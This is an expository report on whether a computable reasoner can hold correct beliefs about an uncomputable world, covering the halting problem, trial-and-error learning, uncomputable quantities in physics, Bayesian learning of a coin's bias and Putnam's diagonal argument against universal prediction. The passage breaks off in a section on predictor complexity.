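# Can a computable reasoner have correct beliefs about an uncomputable world?

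## Computable reasoners, uncomputable worlds and correct beliefs

Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which questions a step-by-step procedure can answer. Some precisely stated questions have correct answers that no such procedure can give in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program ever stops. A world containing an object that gave the right answer for every program would have an uncomputable feature, meaning a sequence, quantity or behaviour that no program can reproduce. A computable reasoner is one whose beliefs and predictions are all outputs of a single program run on its observations. Computers are reasoners of this kind, and humans may be too. What such a reasoner can get right about an uncomputable world depends a good deal on what counts as a correct belief.

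Suppose a person finds a box with a keyboard and two lamps. When she types in a program, the box lights either the green lamp, meaning "stops", or the red lamp, meaning "never stops". She tries a few hundred programs and also runs each one on her own computer. Every program that got a green lamp stops, some only after weeks, and every program that got a red lamp is still running. She comes to believe that the box is a halting device, which answers the halting question correctly for every program. Her belief may well be true, but she has no method of her own for producing the box's answers, and she will never finish checking them.

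### Programs and the halting problem

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. Alan Turing's 1936 model makes this precise, and Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a simple version. The machine has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding a 0 or a 1, and a processing unit that is always in one of finitely many internal states. Each command specifies, for a given state and symbol read, which symbol to write, whether to move one square or stay put, and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it enters a special halting state, though some machines never do. Since a machine is defined by a finite list of commands, a number can encode it, and one machine can take another machine's number (or its own) as input. A single universal machine can then simulate all the others.

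No program solves the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof. Suppose that some program H did solve it, so that for any program p and any input, H determines in finitely many steps whether p stops on that input. Then we can write a program q that takes any program p as input and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. If p stops, q loops forever, and if p doesn't stop, q stops at once. When q is run on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H does not exist. Mathematicians call the argument diagonal because q behaves differently from every program p on p's own text, and those cases lie along the diagonal of a table with programs down the side and their texts, in the same order, along the top.

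Textbooks commonly credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the problem nor this proof, and that Turing's machines have no provision for stopping. They trace the argument to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the framework is his and he proved closely related problems unsolvable.

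The proof rules out a program that answers every halting question, but it does not rule out the box, because the box is not a program. The person could wire the box to a computer and build q with the box in place of H, but the resulting machine would not be a program in Turing's sense, and the box answers questions only about programs. *Recursive Functions* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general result that machines with access to an outside source of answers have their own halting problem, which no machine with the same access can solve.

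The halting problem is hard because of the programs that never stop. If a program stops, running it for long enough will show that it does, but a program that has run for a year without stopping might still stop tomorrow. Only the infinite list of answers as a whole is uncomputable. For the first thousand programs, some program prints the right answers, because one of the possible tables of a thousand entries is correct and a program can simply contain that table, even if nobody knows which table it is. So no finite record of the box's behaviour could prove that the box does something a program cannot.

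### Computable sequences, numbers and probabilities

An infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if one program, given any position n, returns the nth entry and stops. Belot gives a short argument that most sequences are not computable. There are only countably many programs, so they can compute only countably many of the uncountably many sequences. The box gives an example of an uncomputable sequence, the halting sequence. Given a numbered list of all programs, its nth entry is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it does not.

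Defining computability for real numbers takes more care. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) described the computable numbers as those whose decimals are "calculable by finite means". Hamkins and Nenu explain why later mathematicians replaced this definition. Suppose one program has so far printed 0.22222 and another has printed 0.77777. If the pattern continues, their sum is 0.99999..., but a later pair of digits may add up to ten or more, and the carry would then make the sum begin 1.00000. No general procedure for adding two such numbers can therefore safely print even the first digit of the sum. On the modern definition, a real number is computable if a program, given n, returns a fraction within 1/2^n of it. Both definitions count the same numbers as computable, but a program can add and multiply them if it works with approximations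 instead of digits. This report uses "to any precision" in the modern sense.

A probability measure on sequences assigns a probability to each finite opening string, such as 0110, so that the probability of a string equals the sum of the probabilities of its two one-step continuations. The measure is computable if one program, given any string and any k, returns the string's probability to within 1/2^k. The measure for a fair coin is computable, since each string of length n has probability 1/2^n. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the measure is computable exactly when p is a computable number.

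The fair coin also shows that uncomputable and random are different ideas. Each sequence has probability zero under the coin's measure, and the computable sequences are countable, so the coin produces an uncomputable sequence with probability one, even though the law behind it is computable. The halting sequence, by contrast, is uncomputable but not random. Belot describes a standard test of randomness in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at fair odds on each entry before seeing it. A gambler following a simple program can win without limit on the halting sequence. Infinitely many programs on the list stop at their first command, and anyone can recognise them by inspection, so the gambler stakes everything on "stops" for those and nothing on the rest. The halting sequence is also highly compressible. Suppose a person is told that 617 of the first thousand programs stop,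 a number that takes ten binary digits to write. She can work out all thousand entries by running the programs side by side until 617 have stopped, since the remaining 383 never will.

A chaotic system can follow a computable rule, even though small differences in its starting state grow quickly and defeat forecasters who know that state only roughly. For example, one textbook rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Each step multiplies an error by at most four, so knowing the start to within 1/2^(2n+k) is enough to know the result of n steps to within 1/2^k. If the start is a computable number, a program can supply it to that precision.

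A question can be computable even if answering it would take an impractical amount of computation. For example, a program can determine whether another program stops within 10^100 steps by running it for that many steps, but no physical computer would last long enough to finish. This matters for a bounded reasoner, which is a computable reasoner with limited time or memory. Even without such a limit, a computable reasoner could not solve the halting problem.

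### Answers by trial and error

For any program, the person without a box can answer "does not stop", run the program, and change her answer to "stops" if it ever does. Her final answer is always correct, but she can't always tell whether her current answer is final.

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* turned this policy into a theory. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if a decision procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times and nobody has to be able to tell whether it has finished. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless series of guesses, and called a problem solved in the limit if eventually all the guesses are correct and the same. Questions that can be answered this way are called limit-computable. Putnam called them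 decidable by "empirical" means. Someone who always trusts the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and then be right from then on, without ever being sure of it.

The halting question needs at most one change of answer, but other questions may need more. One example is whether an even number of the first n programs eventually stop. The person starts with "yes", since she has seen none stop and zero is even, and reverses her answer each time another program stops. She reverses it at most n times for a given n, but no single limit on reversals makes this method work for every n. Putnam treated questions with a fixed limit separately and proved that they form a smaller class, made up of the questions that can be built from halting-type questions using "and", "or" and "not".

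The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Joseph Shoenfield (1959) with the result that a yes-or-no question about numbers is limit-computable precisely when a program could decide it given access to the answers to the halting problem. So the box would let the person settle with certainty exactly the questions she could already settle in the limit.

Some questions are harder still. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by how many alternating uses of "for all" and "there exists", ranging over whole numbers, are needed to state them in terms of facts that a program can check. "Does this program stop?" is on the first level because it means that *there exists* a step at which the program stops. Its denial is also on the first level because it means that *for all* steps the program is still running. "Does this program stop on every input?" is on the second level because it means that *for all*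 inputs *there exists* a step at which the program stops. A problem that Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, whether a program goes on printing digits forever, has the same form.

The box would help with the second-level question of whether a program stops on every input, but would not settle it. The person could enter one input after another, and a single red lamp would show that the answer is no, but no number of green lamps would show that it is yes. Trial and error without the box also fails. Putnam proved that it works for exactly the questions that one can state in both second-level forms, one starting with "for all" and the other with "there exists". The question about every input has only the "for all" form.

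### Two Church-Turing theses

The argument that a computable reasoner must live in a computable world, because the reasoner is part of that world and obeys the same physics, rests on a confusion between two claims with nearly the same name.

The Church-Turing thesis, as formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, where an effective method is one that somebody can set out in a finite number of exact instructions. Copeland and Shagrir stress in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that Alonzo Church and Turing had in mind computation by a human clerk who follows rules. If the thesis is right, a program could follow any systematic way of forming beliefs that people could write down and follow mechanically.

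The physical version of the Church–Turing thesis concerns what physical systems can do. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish at least three strengths of it and hold that, at the present stage of physics, nobody knows whether any of them is true. Two are relevant here, the bold thesis and the modest thesis. *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, a 2006 abstract, states the bold thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system can do, and the modest thesis as the claim that it can compute any physically computable function. Piccinini (2011) defends the modest thesis in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*. The bold thesis covers everything that happens in nature, while the modest thesis covers only processes that count as computing something.

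Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, gave some support to a physical thesis by proving that any machine that satisfies four idealised physical principles is equivalent to some Turing machine. But the proof doesn't cover machines outside those principles, and Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, ask how Gandy's class of machines relates to the class of all ideal physical computing machines. Shagrir and Pitowsky, in *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis*, describe a device that is compatible with general relativity and computes a function that no Turing machine computes. They argue that such a device would not refute the Church-Turing thesis, though it might be a counterexample to Gandy's thesis. Similarly, the person's box would refute the bold physical thesis, and the modest one too if what goes on inside it counts as computing, but we would learn nothing new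 from it about what a clerk with a rulebook can do.

The idea of a computable reasoner in an uncomputable world is therefore consistent. Reading the lamps does not make the person uncomputable, because her beliefs can still be the output of a program that takes her observations, including the lamps, as input. The Church-Turing thesis does not settle whether human beings are computable reasoners. It covers the rules people could write down, and a brain might conceivably do something else. If physics allows uncomputable devices, we cannot take it for granted that brains are not among them. The results about computable reasoners apply to people only on the assumption that brains are computable.

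### What counts as a correct belief

The person's beliefs about her box can be correct in several ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

She may want good predictions of what comes next, such as which lamp will light for the program she is about to type. Belot calls this the problem of extrapolation and distinguishes it from identification, the problem of finding out which hypothesis about the whole sequence is true. Success at prediction comes in degrees. One forecaster may always favour the right outcome with barely more than even confidence, while another becomes almost certain of it as the record grows. Anyone choosing a way to score predictions has to decide how much that difference matters.

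She may instead want to learn a quantity, such as a physical constant. At every moment her estimate is a fraction, which a program can print. Her belief counts as correct if, for each n, her estimates eventually come within 1/2^n of the true value and stay there. The true value need not be computable, because measurements can supply information that no program could have generated. But it matters whether she knows, at a given moment, how close her estimate is.

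A general hypothesis, such as "the lamps are right about every program", covers infinitely many cases, and the question is whether some method can reach the correct verdict on it. Kelly and Schulte's *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (1995) gives exact standards for this. A method reads longer and longer finite records and after each one returns "true", "false" or no verdict. It refutes a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually rejects the hypothesis when it is false and never does so when it is true. It verifies a hypothesis with certainty if it eventually accepts the hypothesis when it is true and never does so when it is false. It decides a hypothesis in the limit if its verdicts eventually settle on the correct one, with no signal that they have settled. Kelly and Schulte require success on every possible stream of observations, because on any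 single stream a method could be correct without looking at the data, by always returning "true" or always returning "false". They also show that these standards correspond to levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, as they do for questions about numbers. Verification or refutation with certainty corresponds to the first level, and decision in the limit to the second. In the case of the box, a wrong red lamp will be exposed when its program stops, but if a green lamp is wrong, its program will run forever and no finite period of watching it run will prove the mistake.

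Finally, a belief can be true because the world is as the belief represents it. "The lamps are right about every program" is a short sentence, and a program can store it and reason from it without being able to derive the answers it implies. Suppose the box really is a halting device, and a neighbour believes the lamps are right for the first billion programs anyone types and wrong after that. Neither of them will live to type a billion programs, so they may agree on every prediction they ever make, yet her belief is true and his is false. The truth of her belief doesn't make her a better forecaster, either. If a program has been running on her computer for a year, she still has to guess which colour the lamp will show, even though she knows its answer will be right.

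## Uncomputable quantities and how far measurement reveals them

Nobody has found a device that solves the halting problem, but an uncomputable feature of the world could be harder to notice, such as a single number that an experiment measures. Several physicists and mathematicians have looked for uncomputable quantities in the equations of physics, but none of their examples shows that nature contains one. If nature does contain one, a computable reasoner may still be able to measure it to any precision.

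### An uncomputable number

Uncomputable numbers are easy to define. Geroch and Hartle (1986), in *Computability and physical theories*, use the number

K = α₁/3 + α₂/9 + α₃/27 + ...

where αₙ is 1 if the nth program on a fixed list stops and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who could work out K to any precision could read off the α's one by one and so solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so K is uncomputable.

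A program can still approach K from below. It runs the first ten programs for ten steps each and adds up the terms for those that have stopped, then does the same with the first hundred programs and a hundred steps, and so on. The sums never decrease, and they converge to K, but no program can determine in general how far a given sum is from K. As Geroch and Hartle point out, if the first program stops only after 10^17 steps, the sum will jump by about a third very late in the process.

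### Waves that meet at a point

The wave equation describes how a disturbance such as sound spreads through space. Around 1980 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards constructed a solution to this equation in three dimensions. A program can compute the wave's starting amplitude everywhere, but no program can compute its amplitude one unit of time later.

A wave with the same shape in every direction shows how this can happen. Suppose the wave starts at rest, with amplitude f(r) at distance r from a central point, and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. Ripples from every point at distance 1 reach the centre together at time 1. The amplitude at the centre is then f(1) + f′(1), where f′(1) is the slope of the starting profile at distance 1.

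A program may be able to compute f but not this slope. If the profile's slope at a distance 1/n to either side of r = 1 is the nth of the sums that approach K, then its slope at r = 1 is K. A program can still compute f to any given precision by ignoring a narrow enough interval around r = 1, because the slope is never more than 1 and so f changes by no more than the width of the interval. But if f(1) is, say, zero, the amplitude at the centre at time 1 is K.

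The usual reply is that the example depends on how one measures the difference between two waves. Two starting profiles can have almost the same amplitude everywhere but very different slopes, and focusing turns the difference in slope into a difference in amplitude. Physicists often compare waves by the energy of their difference, which takes slopes into account. The wave equation conserves energy, so a difference that is small in this sense stays small. Pour-El and Richards also proved that, by this measure, a computable starting wave always develops into a computable wave.

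The two results are compatible because a wave can be computable in the energy sense even though its amplitude at a particular point is not. A real detector has some width, so it responds to the average amplitude over a small region, which a program can compute. As the detector shrinks, its readings approach K, but no program can determine how small the detector must be for a given precision. An experimenter would also have to prepare the starting wave with unlimited accuracy. Geroch and Hartle, who cite the Pour-El and Richards papers, note that such field theories require a technician with considerable power to control the initial conditions.

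### Measurable numbers and quantum gravity

Geroch and Hartle wanted a precise way to ask whether a physical theory has uncomputable consequences. They call a number measurable if there is a finite set of instructions that a technician with raw materials could follow to estimate it by experiment, as a fraction, to within any allowed error. For example, π is measurable in a theory of solid discs in flat space, because the technician can make a disc on a lathe and divide its circumference by its diameter.

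The raw materials must be unprepared, because if someone could hand the technician two rods of carefully chosen lengths, every number would be measurable as the ratio of some pair of rods. For the same reason, the ratio of the Earth's mass to the Moon's does not count as measurable, but the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's does.

Every computable number is measurable, since the instructions can tell the technician to build a computer and run a program that calculates the number. It is less clear whether every measurable number is computable. Geroch and Hartle argue that the numbers specified by familiar theories are computable, because those theories mostly consist of differential equations that a computer can solve to any precision. They exclude constants whose values must be found by experiment, such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic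 forces. The theory does not define such a constant mathematically, so they see no number whose computability one could investigate.

Quantum gravity might be different. In one approach, physicists predict the value of an observable quantity by taking a weighted average over all possible four-dimensional geometries of a closed universe. To make this average precise, they can build each geometry from four-dimensional counterparts of triangles, with n corners in total, then calculate the average for each n and see what it approaches as n grows. They must remove duplicates, which are different arrangements of blocks that form the same space, but no program can determine in every case whether two arrangements do so. As with the box's answers, some program contains the correct list of distinct spaces for any one value of n, but no single program produces the list for every n.

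This does not prove that the predictions are uncomputable, since there might be another way to calculate them. Geroch and Hartle illustrate the point with a number that looks as uncomputable as K:

M = 1/(3·L₁) + 1/(9·L₂) + 1/(27·L₃) + ...

Here Lₙ is the number of steps that the nth program takes to stop, and the sum omits programs that never stop. No program can compute every Lₙ. But if the nth program is still running after a thousand steps, its term is less than a thousandth of 1/3ⁿ, whether or not it ever stops. A program can therefore compute M to any precision by running enough programs for long enough.

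Geroch and Hartle list further doubts about the gravity example. The averages for each n might be uncomputable and still approach a computable limit, physicists might decide to leave the duplicates in, and the correct theory may look nothing like this sum. They still regard quantum gravity as a serious candidate for a theory that no algorithm can apply. Physicists working with such a theory might need one new idea to predict a result to within 1% and another to reach 0.1%. Geroch and Hartle think this would be inconvenient for physics but far from disastrous.

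### Materials that encode a program

Another candidate is the spectral gap of a quantum system, which is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. The gap strongly affects how a material behaves at low temperatures. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no program can take a description of the forces between neighbouring particles and determine, in every case, whether the material has a gap.

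Their materials are square grids of particles, L along each side. One rule governs every pair of neighbours in a row, and another governs every pair of neighbours in a column. They ask what happens to the gap as L grows without limit. For each whole number n, they construct rules under which the material has a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal machine stops on input n. If the machine never stops, the material is gapless, meaning that a continuous range of energies begins at the lowest one.

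The construction builds on Richard Feynman's idea that the lowest-energy state of a quantum system can contain every step of a computation in superposition. One number in the interaction rules contains the binary digits of n, and the computation starts by reading them. The rules also force the particles into a non-repeating pattern of tiles that contains ever larger squares. A copy of the computation occupies one edge of each square, and the length of that edge limits the copy's memory and running time. Each copy that reaches the halting state adds a little energy.

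Cubitt and colleagues then add a simple state with energy zero and a continuous band of states whose energies depend on the computations. If the machine stops, every square above a certain size adds some energy. The total grows with the area of the grid and raises the band above the simple state, leaving a gap. If the machine never stops, the band stays at the lowest energies and there is no gap.

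The uncomputability appears only in the limit of infinite size. For any finite grid, a program can calculate the energies to any precision, though it may take impractically long. A laboratory sample could not settle whether every program halts. It could reveal that a program halts only if it were large enough for the program to finish running inside it, so the experimenter could learn as much by running the program. She could test larger and larger samples and answer "no gap" until a gap appeared, which is the same trial-and-error policy that works for the halting problem.

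The result shows that measuring larger and larger samples can be misleading. Some of these materials look gapless until the sample reaches a certain size, then suddenly have a gap of 1, and no program can calculate that size in general from the interaction rules. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their models are highly artificial, that each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and that they do not know whether the results still hold after small changes to the rules. They also left open whether the result holds for a single line of particles, which *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) later settled. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) surveys many related results, the earliest mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s.

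### The claim that the universe is not algorithmic

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from results of this kind. They argue that no algorithmic theory could describe all of physics, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

Faizal and colleagues treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, with a precise language, a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. If the axioms are consistent and strong enough to express arithmetic, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements in the language have no proof in the system. Tarski's undefinability theorem implies that the theory also cannot define truth for its own language. They propose to supplement the theory with a truth predicate, a non-algorithmic device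 that certifies true statements the axioms cannot prove. They hold that this predicate operates in nature, cite the spectral gap as part of their evidence, and conclude that any simulation would leave something out.

They also use a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's about the complexity of a string of symbols, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin showed that a formal system cannot prove, of any particular string, that its complexity exceeds a certain bound. They wrongly take this to mean that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. Many complex statements are easy to prove. For example, "x = x" is provable however complex the number x is.

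The main objection is that a process can follow rules even if nobody can prove everything about what the rules will produce. In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) makes this point with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Patterns in the game can imitate any program, so no program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. A laptop can still run the game, because each step requires only counting neighbours. Redden concludes that Faizal and colleagues would need to show that nature has to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next.

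His single example is enough to refute the inference that undecidability makes simulation impossible. A participant in an online discussion of the paper, *Universe can't be a simulation?*, independently raised the same example. Another participant objected that Faizal and colleagues rely on a disputed argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths beyond the reach of any program.

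Faizal and colleagues also suggest that unprovable statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, but they do not derive any such fact from Gödel's theorem. Whether a program could reproduce the universe depends on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which Gödel's theorem does not settle. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2025) assumes a form of that thesis and proves that we could be living in a simulation, even one we are running ourselves.

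### A coin with an uncomputable bias

A constant that physicists can only measure, such as the fine-structure constant, might be uncomputable. A constant drawn at random from a continuous range would be uncomputable with probability one, just like an endless sequence of fair coin tosses. No measurement could show whether the constant is computable, because every measurement has a margin of error, and any such margin contains both computable and uncomputable numbers. But a computable reasoner can learn the constant's value as precisely as measurement allows without knowing which kind of number it is.

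Suppose the person with the box also finds a coin that lands heads with probability θ, independently on each toss. The binary digits of θ are the halting sequence, with a 1 for each program on the list that stops and a 0 for each that doesn't, so θ is uncomputable for the same reason as K. The person knows nothing about where the coin's bias came from.

She starts with a uniform prior, which treats all biases between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the bias is p, a particular record of n tosses with k heads has probability p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). Her probability that the next toss lands heads is therefore

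∫ p^(k+1)(1 − p)^(n−k) dp / ∫ p^k(1 − p)^(n−k) dp = (k + 1)/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Before any tosses this gives 1/2, and after three heads in three tosses it gives 4/5. A very short program can carry out the calculation.

By the strong law of large numbers, the proportion of heads k/n converges to θ with probability 1. Her prediction differs from k/n by at most 1/(n + 2), so it converges to θ too. This argument holds whether or not θ is computable, because the information about θ comes from the coin tosses.

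Her prior gives probability zero to every exact value, including θ, but it gives some probability to every interval around θ, however narrow. That is enough for nearly all of her probability to move into a narrow interval around θ as the tosses accumulate.

Learning is slow, however. After n tosses, the standard deviation of the proportion of heads is at most 1/(2√n). To get roughly m binary digits, she needs two standard deviations to be no larger than 1/2^m, which takes up to 4^m tosses. Each further digit therefore takes about four times as many tosses as the one before.

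| Binary digits of θ | Tosses needed | Time at a million tosses per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days |
| 30 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 37,000 years |
| 40 | about 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 billion years |

A digit may take more tosses to settle if θ lies very close to a value where the digits change. A bias of 0.4999 starts with the binary digit 0 and a bias of 0.5001 starts with 1, so an estimate of 0.5 with a margin of 0.001 would not settle even the first digit. But θ cannot lie exactly at such a value, because its digits would then all be the same from some point on, and a program could print them. So with probability 1, enough tosses will settle any given digit.

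She can also tell how accurate her estimate from the coin is likely to be. Whatever the bias, the probability that the proportion of heads is off by ε or more after n tosses is at most 1/(4nε²). The sums that approach K from below have no comparable error bound. They never exceed K, but they may remain far too low for an unknown length of time.

If the person knew how θ was related to the list of programs, she could use the coin to answer halting questions. Suppose she tosses it 10,000 times and gets 3,700 heads. If the first program stopped, θ would be at least 1/2, and getting only 3,700 heads would be almost impossible. She can therefore be practically certain that the first program never stops, which she could not have concluded just from running it. But she could never learn from the tosses alone that θ has anything to do with programs.

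She does not learn to predict individual tosses, either, because they would remain a matter of chance even if she knew θ exactly. She succeeds because the uncomputable feature is a single number and every toss gives her some information about it. The lamps on her box instead give a new fact for each program, and no computable method predicts every such sequence.

### Naming a program for the bias

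The person may also want an exact description of the bias, such as "one third" or a program that prints its digits. If the bias is θ, no such program exists. Even if the bias is computable, she may be unable to find one.

A similar difficulty arises with sequences that involve no chance. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, give the example of a machine that prints 30 binary digits matching the start of π. These digits also match the start of 47627751/15160384, so π is only a guess, although a longer record might rule out the fraction. No computable method can guess a program after each digit and, for every computable sequence, eventually guess only correct programs. Some programs print finitely many digits and then run forever without printing more, and a computable method has no general way to exclude them.

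Paul Vitányi and Nick Chater claimed in a 2013 preprint that a computable method could identify any computable bias of a coin from its tosses. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that no such method exists. They also proved that, for any fixed probability greater than zero, no computable method has at least that probability of success on each coin with a computable bias.

Roughly, the proof constructs a bias on which a given method goes wrong. After finitely many tosses, the method can have named only finitely many programs. Some biases it has not named are so close to the current one that they make the same tosses almost equally likely. A program can therefore search for a small range of biases on which the method is likely to be wrong, then a smaller range inside it, and so on. These ranges narrow to a single bias, which is computable because a program can find them.

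Vitányi and Chater later corrected their claim and proved a weaker one. Their method works if the possible biases come from a suitable list of programs, all of which are known to define a number. For instance, it can identify any bias that is a fraction, because a program can list all the fractions without including anything that fails to define a number.

Bienvenu and colleagues also found a positive result for a more lenient standard. They count a probability measure as an acceptable explanation of a sequence if the sequence passes every computable statistical test for randomness under that measure. One computable method eventually names only acceptable explanations for every sequence that has a computable one. The method looks for explanations that are simple and fit the record so far well. But it may keep switching explanations forever, and there may be no limit to how poorly they fit.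 If the method has to keep the fit within some fixed bound, the negative result applies again.

The person's estimates converge to the bias of any such coin with probability 1. Anyone can use the estimates to forecast or bet on tosses without finding a program that computes the exact bias.

### Exact readings and noisy readings

Bayesian updating is easy for the coin because every finite record of heads and tails has a positive probability, so a program only has to divide one computable number by another that is greater than zero. But when a quantity is measured on a continuous scale, such as from 0 to 1, each exact value usually has probability zero, and dividing by zero is undefined. Mathematicians instead define the updated probabilities by a limiting process, such as updating on smaller and smaller intervals around the value.

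No program can carry out Bayesian inference in every case, however long it runs. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed two random quantities between 0 and 1. Their joint distribution is computable, but the distribution of the first, given the exact value of the second, encodes the halting problem.

A simpler example shows how updating can become uncomputable. A computer secretly picks a program from a list, choosing the nth one with probability 1/2^n, and runs it. At each step it also prints one binary digit of a number x. It flips a fair coin for each digit, except that if the secret program stops at that step, the digit is 0 with probability 2/3. Every part of this process is computable. Someone who learns the exact value of x wants to know which program the computer picked.

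Suppose the first program on the list obviously runs forever. Before seeing x, the observer should consider the second program half as likely as the first. If the second program never stops, it makes all the digits fair coin tosses, just as the first does, and the ratio of the second program's probability to the first's stays at 1/2. If the second program stops, one digit has a different probability, and the ratio becomes 2/3 if that digit is 0 and 1/3 if it is 1. So calculating the ratio closely enough would reveal whether the second program stops, and the same goes for every other program on the list. This holds even when x is as simple as 1/3, whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1. Since no program solves the halting problem, no program can calculate all of these ratios.

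An observer who sees only the first m digits avoids this difficulty by running each program for m steps and adjusting its probability if it has stopped. As more digits arrive, her ratios converge to the correct ones, but she cannot always tell whether a ratio will still change.

Ackerman and colleagues proved that updating becomes computable when the measurement includes independent, computable noise whose probability density is bounded and sufficiently smooth. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) gives a simple case in which the noise is equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε. From a reading, the observer then learns only that the true value lies within ε of it. The value usually has a positive probability of falling in that range, so a program can simulate the whole situation many times and keep the runs in which it does.

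In the example with the secret program, noise of this kind blurs the later digits of x. A program that stops very late affects only those digits, so it has almost no effect on the probabilities of different readings. The observer can therefore calculate the ratios to a given precision by running each program for a limited number of steps. The results are the correct probabilities given a noisy reading, but the observer can no longer use them to work out which programs stop.

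## Why no computable method predicts every sequence

Many sequences, unlike the person's coin tosses, aren't governed by a single number that a forecaster can learn, so she has to find a pattern in the order of the entries. In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable rule can find every computable pattern. A computable reasoner therefore has difficulty with prediction even in a computable world.

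### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a formula for how probable any prediction is given any evidence. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam set two conditions for such a formula. If the data follow a computable pattern, the formula must, from some point on, give each next entry a probability above 1/2. A program must also be able to calculate the formula's values, although Putnam's own version of this condition was slightly weaker. No formula meets both conditions.

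Suppose a program calculates, for any finite record of 0s and 1s, the probability that the next entry is 1. We can then write a second program that builds a sequence one entry at a time:

1. Run the forecasting program on the record so far.
2. If it gives 1 a probability above 1/2, add a 0 to the record. Otherwise, add a 1.
3. Go back to step 1.

The forecasting program never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the entry that comes next, however long the record grows. The sequence is still computable, because the second program generates it.

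After k ones in n entries, the person's rule for the coin gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next entry is 1. Applying the three steps to this rule produces the following sequence.

| Record so far | Probability of a 1 | Next entry | Probability the rule gave that entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
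| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The result is 101010..., a pattern most people would recognise by the sixth entry. Her rule misses it because the rule depends only on the number of ones so far, not their positions. She could add a test for alternation, but the improved rule would still be a program, and the three steps would produce another computable sequence on which it fails.

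The second program can make an exact comparison with 1/2 here because the rule's probabilities are fractions. If a forecasting program only approximates its probabilities, no general procedure can tell whether one of them is slightly above 1/2 or exactly 1/2. The second program can then calculate the probability of a 1 to within 0.005 and add a 0 if the result is above 0.505 and a 1 otherwise. The forecasting program will never have given the added entry a probability above 0.51.

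Every forecasting rule fails on some sequence of this kind, including rules that no program can carry out. Computability matters because only an uncomputable rule can succeed on every computable sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the example of a weighted average of all computable probability measures.

Carnap replied that he considered only laws of finite span, under which the probability of an entry depends on a fixed number of entries just before it. Putnam had given the example of a law that every prime-numbered position is red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider it. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish such a law if it were true. Carnap's restriction makes the task easier, but it means giving up the aim of learning every computable pattern.

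Putnam believed that scientists avoid the problem by inventing theories. They can use the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data. If somebody eventually proposes the true computable hypothesis, scientists will come to accept it and never abandon it. Sterkenburg objects that this compares a general scheme with a specific method, and that any specific version of the scheme is in the same position as Carnap's formula. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the whole procedure is computable, so it fails to predict some computable pattern. If people supply them, success depends on whether anyone thinks of the right one.

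### How complex a good predictor must be

The program that generates the sequence a predictor fails on is only a few lines longer than the predictor it contains, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Legg (2006) proves this formally in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* The complexity of a sequence or predictor is again the length of its shortest program, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses on it.

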